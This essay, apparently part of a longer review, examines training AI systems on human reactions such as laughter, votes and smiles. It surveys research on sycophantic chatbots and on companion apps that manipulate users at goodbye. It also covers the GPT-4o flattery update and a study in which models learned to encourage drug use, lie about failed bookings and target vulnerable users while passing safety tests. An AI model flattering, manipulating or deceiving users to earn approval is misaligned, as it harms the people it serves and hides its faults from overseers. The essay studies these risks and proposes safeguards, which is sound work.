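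The second and fifth are the main points of dispute. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) sides with Hibbard and argues that the scenario assumes a machine that reasons from explicit goal statements and never doubts its conclusions. If its programmers told it that the plan resulted from a design error, it would have to answer "I don't care." He thinks a machine that knew its reasoning could be faulty would take the complaint seriously. He also expects safer behaviour from a design in which many weak constraints shape each decision, as he believes they do in human brains, because no single faulty goal could take over.

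Yudkowsky considered a machine that checks its plans with its programmers. He argued that if its goal is to satisfy them, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any improvement to the code. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. His objection is fair if checking is a strict requirement that comes before everything else. It fails if approval is just another quantity to increase, like a laugh used as a reward, because the machine can then gain approval by changing the people who give it.

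Loosemore is right that nobody has shown that every intelligent machine would behave this way, and systems trained on rewards may learn habits that don't amount to pursuing the reward. Yudkowsky's objection still shows that good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong system with the same reward would behave. This conclusion requires only a reasonable chance that all five conditions hold, though Yudkowsky's wording implies much more certainty.

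In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) identifies a different fault in his own idea. He concedes that in the version where the reward is people's long-term life satisfaction instead of their expressions, a machine would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He says that this makes the argument about smiley faces moot. This fault is a more serious problem for designers than the smiley faces were, because a better measure of happiness would not fix it.

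His suggestion to reward a machine when people want its company has the same fault. The machine could earn that reward by becoming better company or by making people lonelier.

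## Sycophancy and manipulation: other ways to win a good reaction

A machine that made people lonelier so that they wanted its company would be manipulating them. Today's chatbots can use milder methods to win a good reaction without a good joke or answer, such as praising a weak business plan or sounding hurt when someone logs off. According to premise 4, a system rewarded with laughter will learn to use such methods instead of amusing people. Most of the evidence comes from systems that win votes, ratings or longer conversations, so it counts for or against premise 4 only to the extent that rewarding laughter fails in the same ways.

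### Where kindness ends

Pleasant remarks are often true, so agreement alone doesn't make a system sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, a preference or someone's view of themselves when the situation calls for a correction. Its grading method first labels how well supported the user's claim is, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A chatbot that tells a baker her sourdough recipe will work scores high for agreement, but the reply is sycophantic only if the recipe is going to fail.

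Tact softens bad news without withholding it. An editor who says "it really gets going on page three" is telling the writer to cut the first two pages. Tone and content also affect people differently. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied the two separately in replies to people who imagined themselves in a quarrel. Replies that approved of what these people had done made them much surer they were in the right, while a warm, chatty style made no clear difference. A designer can therefore make an assistant friendlier without making it agree more.

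Manipulation bypasses people's judgement and doesn't have to please anyone. For example, a companion app that pretends to grab a user by the arm as they leave is manipulating them without flattery. A chatbot that praises every poem is sycophantic, but it may not be exploiting any particular weakness.

Comedians also aim at a reaction, and they get it without appealing to people's judgement. They lead the audience to expect one ending and supply another, and people laugh without deciding to. But the audience bought tickets for that, and being briefly misled about how a joke will end does them no harm.

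One rough test is whether people would mind learning why a joke came when it did. A comedy audience already knows why, but a customer would probably mind learning that a salesman had saved his best joke for the paragraph about cancellation fees. The test relies on people finding out, and they often don't. For example, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments frequently described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

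### Three hard cases

A maths tutor makes a joke about pizza when a ten-year-old is about to give up on fractions. The tutor is trying to change what the child does, and the child may not notice, but would probably not object to the reason, and the parents would be pleased. The same joke is harder to defend if the tutor uses it to skip over a wrong answer, or to keep the child going past bedtime because the company charges by the minute. A reward based on giggles would be the same in all three cases.

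Suppose a user tells a companion app at midnight that they need to sleep, and the app replies, "Before you go, did I tell you about the duck who walked into a pharmacy?" If the app finishes the joke and says goodnight, it is doing what a friend might do when saying goodbye, but if it waits for the user to ask about the duck, it is using the unfinished joke to keep them awake.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, give three conditions for a manipulative farewell. It must come after the user has clearly signalled that they are leaving, play on a specific emotion, and exploit emotional vulnerability in an attempt to override their decision. The duck clearly meets the first condition, and meets the second if fear of missing a punchline counts as an emotion. The third is debatable, though most people are easier to tempt late at night.

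In the last case, a user announces with a laugh that they are putting their savings into a restaurant that serves only cold soup, and the assistant laughs too. If the user was joking, the assistant is being good company. If they were half serious, they may take the laugh as approval. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale, a laugh alone would probably count as omission or implicit validation, while a laugh followed by "have you worked out the rent?" would be a soft challenge. The user might laugh again after either reply, so rewarding laughter wouldn't necessarily favour the better one.

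### When users say goodbye

Companion apps already use hooks like the unfinished joke. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short chats with each of six popular apps and then say it was leaving. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies to its goodbye used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did.

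The researchers then tested whether the manipulation works. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, different people read a similar exchange, with a slightly colder neutral goodbye, and rated out of 100 how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

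| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds | Inclined to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

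The "one more thing" hook kept people talking longest, yet it made them no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did. A company that watched for complaints would notice the arm-grabbing but not the hook. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but had no clear effect on whether people expected to enjoy continuing, so longer conversations were a poor sign that people were enjoying themselves.

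De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept typing after a manipulative reply. About 43% answered politely, often while repeating that they had to go, and one told the chatbot "You take care of yourself too". This is better evidence than the older studies of computers and robots that adults are polite to machines even when they don't have to be, although these adults were paid and may have expected researchers to read what they wrote. Someone who says "take care" to a chatbot might well laugh politely at its parting joke.

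De Freitas and colleagues' experiments show that manipulation can raise a measure, but not why the apps manipulate users. A chatbot could become clingy through training that rewards engagement, but a designer could also have instructed it to act that way, or a user could have invented a clingy character, since several of the apps offer user-created characters.

### The GPT-4o update

A change in rewards played a part in the best-known case of sycophancy. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model many people used through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

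The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI says these votes are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also says they can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem. It believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Besides adding the votes, the update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI's early view was that each change may have contributed to the flattery. Its account doesn't describe a version with everything except the votes, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

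Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users liked the model, while some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive. Those reactions included thumbs-up votes, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so the trial was likely to miss any flaw that the votes had encouraged. A developer who trains a system on laughs and then checks it by counting laughs would make the same mistake.

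This case is good evidence that rewarding immediate reactions can make a system more sycophantic, even when other rewards discourage sycophancy. It doesn't show the system pleasing people instead of helping them, since most chatbot requests give it little opportunity for flattery.

### How people respond to flattery

Like the people who tried the GPT-4o update, other people also tend to like a model that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where readers had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

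The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether people thought an AI or a person had written it. In the third, people chatted with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict of their own. The table shows how many points higher or lower people's answers were with approval than with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

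| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | Live chat about own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In their messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of people who had read or heard disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Believing the reply came from an AI made people trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

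Approval changed people's judgement more than it changed their ratings of the reply. But a consistent preference of even half a point on a seven-point scale is easily enough to steer a system that learns from thousands of ratings.

The experiments may overstate how much people like flattery, because the alternative was so unpleasant. In the live chat in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the AI was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would choose to talk to the second version for eight rounds. There was no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was at fault in the situations discussed in the live chat, so some of the people who were told they were right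 may have been right.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer a fairer comparison, because their least flattering assistant had instructions to stay respectful. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one given no special instructions, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be strongly so. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the four ended up correct 82%, 60%, 45% and 9% of the time. All four did about equally well on general-knowledge questions without pressure, so the sycophantic versions could produce the right answers but abandoned them when the user pushed back.

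Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They rated their satisfaction with the accurate version 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. But neither sycophantic version got clearly better ratings than the version without instructions.

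Approval may therefore level off, in which case training on ratings would push a blunt assistant toward agreeing more, but perhaps only weakly toward flattery. With only about 50 people for each version, though, the study could easily have missed a small further gain that training on millions of ratings would detect. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than the disagreement itself.

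How much people prefer agreement also depends on whom researchers ask. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers in three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points among paid workers choosing the more helpful reply, 8.6 among visitors voting on a public website, and only 1.5 among people from five countries in a project about diverse values.

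Most of the preference for agreement was in cases where agreeing was reasonable. But when the user had made a mistaken moral or personal claim, the website's visitors favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the people in the diverse-values project slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The visitors voted for whichever reply they liked, which is closer to what a laughing user does.

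Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that rewards are the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. Before training on people's preferences, the models had learned only from ordinary text and examples of good answers. Their sycophancy scores at that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training on every test. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

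So a sycophantic chatbot may not have learned to flatter from its reward. This weakens premise 4 more as an explanation of existing systems than as a prediction about new ones. The three models were small, and some of the example answers may have come from chatbots that had learned from ratings. Yang and colleagues also didn't test adding live users' votes to a model already in use, as OpenAI did. If a system already knows how to flatter, even a weak reward may be enough to make it flatter more.

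Personal information about users can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training. An assistant that remembers its users to suit their sense of humour might also start agreeing with their mistakes.

Developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often a "wet blanket", its term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In an assistant meant to be funny, being a wet blanket could be a worse fault than sycophancy.

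Sycophancy scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which a model appeared substantially more or less sycophantic depending on whether the user asked a question or made a statement. It also describes a concern that researchers typically have an automated judge score responses without checking that people would see the same behaviour as sycophantic.

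### Learning whom to manipulate

Premise 4 predicts manipulation as well as flattery, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show that a language model can learn it from users' reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and repeated a simple loop:

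1. The model talked to simulated users, starting from a pool of about 128,000 opening situations.
2. Another language model, playing the users, rated the replies.
3. The researchers kept the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, as if users had given them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model to produce more replies like the first kind and fewer like the second.

They did this in four settings, in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than an honest one.

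| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | Having tried it and had a good time | To leave out the dangers |
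| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The users' background descriptions suggested that this 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the other 98% were independent and preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage drug use in the 2% and to give the rest good advice. It still learned to tell the two groups apart when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

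A simplified calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose that 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only for honest advice, and the other two only for encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice earns 98 thumbs-up, while encouraging everyone earns two. Advising the 98 honestly and encouraging the other two earns all 100. The model therefore loses no approval by exploiting the two, provided it can recognise them. A designer would see the approval rate rise from 98% to 100% and probably be pleased.

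Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They mixed ordinary safety training into the loop, in some runs making it up to 75% of the data. In the therapy setting this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about failed bookings to discouraging users from travelling, which the filter was less likely to flag. For example, it raised doubts about the weather in New York.

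Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger the bad behaviour.

The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the simulated users so that harmful replies would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that the setting with risky advice is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such users, not how common they are. Larson's office chatbot didn't learn to exploit its flawed reward, perhaps because it seldom tried the tricks that worked. That obstacle may not apply to encouraging users, which chatbots do all the time.

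The result also suggests that premise 4 could be false for most users and true for a few. A joke-telling assistant might learn to tell good jokes to 98 users and to win laughs from two lonely ones by agreeing with everything they say. Its average funniness would hardly change, so an evaluator checking whether it pleased people instead of amusing them would have to find those two users and check them separately.

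### Votes compared with laughs and smiles

People can decide not to vote on a response, but they may laugh at it before they have decided anything. This might make laughs a more honest signal than votes, or one that a system can exploit more easily.

There are good reasons to expect more honesty from laughter than from votes. Spontaneous laughter is hard to produce on demand, and when Mitschke and colleagues asked people to hide their smiles, the small ones that escaped were especially closely related to how funny people found the jokes. Flattery may also earn fewer laughs than votes. A user told they were right to shout at their sister might give a thumbs-up but probably won't laugh. Few users vote, while a microphone picks up everyone's laughs, so a small group of keen voters would have less influence.

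The argument that laughter and smiles are easier to exploit also starts from people's lack of control over them. People can reconsider before they vote, and withhold a thumbs-up from a reply they enjoyed but shouldn't have, but they laugh before they have time to reconsider. They laugh at cruel jokes and wish they hadn't, and a reward for laughter counts only the laugh. If manipulation works by bypassing people's judgement, a reaction that comes before judgement is a convenient target. A user who notices that an app is manipulating them would also find it much harder to stop smiling than to stop voting.

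Faces and voices would also make it easier to learn who is susceptible to manipulation. Williams and colleagues' model had to rely on hints in written descriptions, but an assistant with a camera could detect which compliment made someone smile and try a similar one a minute later.

Both arguments can be right, because a laugh can be a genuine sign of a feeling that someone brought about unfairly. People who are tickled without agreeing to it, for example, may still really laugh. Because laughter is hard to fake, it is harder for users to deceive the system by pretending to be amused, but this doesn't stop the system from manipulating them.

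Neither argument applies to every laugh, since people have some control over much of the laughter in conversation. People can give a polite laugh, like a vote, to please someone, and they are more likely to laugh politely when that person has power over them. The research on votes and ratings may apply fairly directly to those laughs. It probably applies least when someone alone with a screen bursts out laughing at a pun.

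None of these studies used people's real faces or voices to train a system that could flatter them. Williams and colleagues used simulated ratings, and OpenAI used votes. The chatbot that Jaques and colleagues rewarded when users typed "ha" became the most supportive of its group, which fits premise 4, but typing "ha" is as deliberate as voting. The joke-telling robot and the drawing program did learn from real faces, but the robot had a fixed stock of material and the program could only draw, so neither had much room for sycophancy. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites new benchmarks of sycophancy in models that process audio or video. These benchmarks measure how much a model flatters people, but they don't show what it would learn if people's laughs became its reward.

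Researchers could test premise 4 directly by training three copies of one capable model, the first on thumbs-up votes, the second on recorded laughs and the third on ratings of funniness. All three would tell jokes and respond to the same set of bad business plans, and judges who didn't know which copy was which would rate the jokes and the advice. If the premise is right, the copy trained on laughs should give worse advice than the copy trained on funniness, and its jokes should be no better than they were before training. The researchers would need to report results for lonely or dependent users separately, because an overall average could hide the harm, as it did with the 2%.

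## Evidence instead of a goal: safer ways to use reactions

A designer can use laughs as evidence about jokes without training a system to get as many laughs as possible, just as a doctor can use a thermometer to check for infection without making a lower reading the goal of treatment. There are several ways to do this, but each leaves some errors in place, so a designer will usually need more than one.

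### Comparing like with like

The simplest precaution is to compare a person's reaction to a joke only with the same person's other reactions in the same setting:

adjusted reaction = (reaction − person's average in that setting) / person's standard deviation in that setting

Ann and Ben smiled for very different lengths of time at the same three jokes, but both would score 1.22 for their favourite. The adjustment removes most of the difference between people who smile a lot and people who don't, and between evenings alone and evenings with friends.

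Adjusting scores for the person and the setting doesn't correct for flattery, because a compliment can draw extra laughter from the same person in the same room. It also can't show whether the assistant is getting funnier overall, since each person's adjusted scores average zero however good the jokes are. And the software has to know whether the user is alone, which may mean listening for other people who never agreed to it.

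### Learning what a reaction means

A designer whose software counts every smile as a success assumes they already know what a smile means. To test that assumption by calibration, researchers record people's reactions to events whose value is already known, then train a model to predict the value from the reaction.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, did this with 17 people, mostly computer science students, who watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew which events were good for them. By design, the taxi often headed for roadblocks and parked cars, which gave people plenty to react to.

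The researchers told the observers only that they were recording reactions for research. This made the observers less likely to perform for the camera than the museum visitors, who had done so when they thought a game character was learning from their faces. A neural network then learned to predict the value of each event from a few seconds of facial and head movement, without seeing the game.

Smiles were common but had no strong link with either good or bad events, so rewarding the taxi for them would have taught it very little about driving. Nods tended to follow good events, and furrowed brows tended to follow bad ones.

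Cui and colleagues tested the trained network in three ways:

- **Same people, new recordings.** The network ranked the three kinds of object by value better than chance.
- **New people, live.** A taxi that learned from the faces of ten new observers earned more than a randomly driven one in nine of the ten sessions.
- **A different task.** Fourteen of the original observers watched a robot arm sort cans from other rubbish. The network ranked eight of the arm's movements from their pooled reactions, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one.

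These are small tests, and a random driver is easy to beat. People also found the faces hard to read. When six of the researchers tried to rank the objects from the observers' reactions, only one clearly did better than guessing.

The live taxi used faces as evidence about its task, and a smile earned it nothing. It considered every way of matching the three values to the three kinds of object, and updated the probability of each match as people reacted:

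P(match | events, reactions) ∝ P(events | reactions, match) × P(match)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The taxi then drove as if the most probable match were correct.

An assistant could learn someone's taste in jokes in the same way. Suppose it starts out thinking a user is equally likely to prefer puns or dry remarks. A user who prefers puns would laugh at a certain pun 30% of the time, and one who prefers dry remarks would laugh at it 15% of the time. A laugh then raises the probability that the user prefers puns from 50% to 67%. If the assistant chuckles after the pun, those rates might rise to 60% and 50%, and a laugh would raise the probability only to 55%. The chuckle gets more laughs, but each laugh is weaker evidence, so an assistant designed to learn the user's taste has no reason to chuckle.

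This protection works only if the model includes the effect of the chuckle. Cui and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it, because their network had no information about what the taxi was doing and the on-screen taxi couldn't flatter anyone. Jokes also have no cash value, so a designer would have to calibrate laughs against ratings, which other people's laughter can distort.

### Asking for a judgement later

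People often rate advice before they find out whether it was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem with shopping assistants. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and could find out what the shop's three televisions offered only by asking the assistant. The researchers trained one assistant on ratings given as soon as the customer had decided, and another on ratings given after the customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement. Language models played the customers and gave all these ratings.

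In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on later ratings admitted that none of the televisions did. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one assistant or the other, using prepared questions and answers.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
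| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that surveyed customers at the checkout would not have known that one assistant was misleading them. But the study covered only one kind of bad outcome, because people who bought nothing received no further information and so couldn't later give a lower rating to an assistant that had put them off a suitable television.

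Developers can sometimes simulate outcomes instead of waiting for real ones. Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what would happen after each purchase. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant then can't improve its rating by raising false hopes.

Later ratings are less of an advantage for jokes, because users usually learn nothing new about a joke by waiting. But a delay can reduce the influence of the assistant's voice, its chuckle and any pressure to be polite. A user could read the joke alone the next morning and rate it in a separate app. The punchline would no longer be a surprise, though, so researchers would also need ratings from people who had never heard the joke.

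A delay is more useful for judging the rest of the conversation. Someone who stayed up for the duck in the pharmacy can say the next morning whether it was worth the lost sleep. Someone whose restaurant plan got a friendly laugh can say a year later whether the advice was any good. Asking later doesn't protect against a system that changes what people want, for example by making them lonelier.

### Requiring a good answer first

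Meta's training added the scores for hearts and helpfulness together. A designer could instead apply the condition that Han and colleagues suggest but didn't test, and count laughs only when an answer is helpful enough:

reward = laughter if helpfulness is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the assistant can give one of three answers.

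| Answer | Helpfulness | Laughter | Scores added | Laughter counted only above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Funny and wrong | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Funny and slightly vague | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Adding the scores rewards the wrong answer more than the correct, plain one. The condition prevents that, but the vague answer still gets the highest reward because helpfulness above 0.8 earns nothing more. A higher threshold would exclude the vague answer, but if the designer sets it too high, hardly any answers will qualify and the system will learn almost nothing from laughter.

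The helpfulness score also has to be hard to game, especially if it comes from another reward model. For a joke-telling assistant, the condition could be a good funniness rating from people who hadn't heard anyone laugh. The assistant would then get no credit for feeble jokes, but it could still add flattery to a good one, so the designer would need a separate check for flattery.

### Keeping laughter out of training

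A designer can also use reactions only to evaluate a system. Meta's model for predicting hearts evaluated earlier versions of the chatbot well, but Han and colleagues had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts. They recommend using the model's scores to block updates that users would like less, but only alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the scores mostly reflect a positive tone.

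Laughter is a more trustworthy check if it wasn't used in training, because the system was never rewarded for tricks that produce it. If users laugh less after an update, the designer can read the conversations to look for the reason.

But choosing between versions by how many laughs they get is a weak form of training on laughter. If a company makes two versions and keeps the one that gets more laughs, the winner will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If each new pair builds on the last winner and varies as much, ten rounds will add up to 5.6 standard deviations. The company can avoid this by investigating when laughter drops but choosing between versions on other grounds.

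### A study of a joke-telling assistant

None of these methods is worth the trouble if ratings already provide everything that laughs do. Researchers could find out with a study like this one:

1. They recruit 200 adults who live alone and agree to have an assistant at home tell them two jokes a day for 25 days. Each person hears 50 jokes from a set of 100, so about 100 people hear each joke.
2. The software chooses the jokes and their order at random. It also randomly tells each joke plainly, with a chuckle afterwards or with a compliment beforehand.
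3. The assistant stays silent for ten seconds after the punchline, so that it doesn't credit a late laugh to something else. The device scores any laughter and compares the person's smile with their expression just before the punchline. It keeps the scores and deletes the recordings.
4. The next morning, a random half of the participants read the jokes alone in a separate app and rate them from 1 to 7. The others never rate anything, which shows whether expecting to give ratings changes how people laugh.
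5. Another 300 people, each alone, hear plain recordings of the jokes in pairs and choose the funnier one. Their choices give each joke a funniness score that doesn't depend on the first group's reactions.

Using only the plain tellings, the researchers would then compare two ways of predicting the funniness scores:

funniness = a + b × average rating

funniness = a + b × average rating + c × average laughter

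Laughter adds information if the second formula predicts clearly better than the first. A correlation between laughter and funniness isn't enough, because laughter may only repeat what the ratings have already shown. The share of variation that the second formula explains is:

(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation of funniness with ratings, r₂ is its correlation with laughter, and r₁₂ is the correlation between ratings and laughter. Suppose r₁ is 0.6 and r₂ is 0.5. Ratings alone explain 36% of the variation in funniness. If r₁₂ is 0.5, adding laughter raises this to 41%. A study with 100 jokes would detect that improvement about 85% of the time. If r₁₂ is 0.83, adding laughter explains no more of the variation, even though its correlation with funniness is still 0.5.

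The test slightly favours ratings because the standard, like the ratings, comes from people's deliberate judgements. A positive result for laughter would therefore be convincing, but a negative one would not rule out that laughs reflect enjoyment that no deliberate judgement captures.

The chuckles and compliments are a separate test of how much laughter comes from the assistant's delivery. If a compliment adds as much laughter as replacing a weak joke with a strong one, laughter would be a risky reward for any assistant that can give compliments.

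Even a good result would not show that training on laughs is safe, because the study tests only two tricks and a trained system might find others. The study would also be too small to find the few users who are easiest to exploit. If they make up 2% of the population, a study of 200 people would include about four of them.

### Consent

The participants in this study would know about the microphone and camera before it began. Cui and colleagues also obtained consent, but didn't fully explain their study until afterwards. A company selling an assistant has no similar endpoint at which to explain everything, and a guest who laughs in the user's kitchen hasn't consented.

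Cui and colleagues warn that companies could read people's reactions to adverts or political messages without consent, and use them to work out sensitive beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. They also point out that openness has a drawback, because people who know a system adapts to their reactions may fake them to steer it. Faking makes the data worse, but it also gives users some control over the system.

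### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include their faces and voices. The preamble to the 2024 text from the Council of the European Union lists amusement as one of these emotions, but excludes software that merely detects an obvious expression, such as a smile, without using it to infer an emotion. The Act therefore probably covers a system that counts smiles to find out who is amused. It probably doesn't cover one that counts hearts or typed laughter, which are not biometric data.

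The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman. By December 2026, all but one of the main rules on reading emotions applied.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
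| Duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

The ban at work and in education has an exception for medical or safety reasons, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows. The law firm Freshfields explains that the ban is mainly meant to prevent discrimination and intrusion where there is an imbalance of power. The same imbalance makes people laugh at a manager's jokes, so the law rules out laughter as a signal in some of the places where it is least reliable. An AI assistant in an office or an AI maths tutor in a school couldn't learn from whether its jokes amused the staff or pupils.

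The ban on manipulation covers deceptive techniques and the exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation, when these distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company didn't intend the harm. The preamble makes some allowance for outside causes that a company couldn't foresee or control, but it would be hard to argue that a reward the company chose is one of them. An unfinished joke that keeps someone up for ten minutes probably doesn't cause significant harm, but a hook that makes them lose sleep every night might, because the preamble includes harm that builds up over time.

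About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

Outside work and education, companies can use software to read people's emotions if they tell them. The law firm William Fry gives the example of a video game that shows a prominent notice before play begins. The duty covers both live analysis and recordings, and breaking it can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the notice doesn't have to give the purpose. EU data protection law does require companies to say why they collect personal data, but users would learn little from a phrase such as "to improve our service" if an assistant was learning how to make them laugh.

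The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the amendments postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market in December 2027 will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Stricter terms apply to systems that public authorities use. It is unclear whether an assistant that keeps learning from its users' laughs would count as changing its design.

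California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. These reminders may interrupt a chatbot that has learned to keep children talking, but they don't stop the operator from training it on children's laughter.
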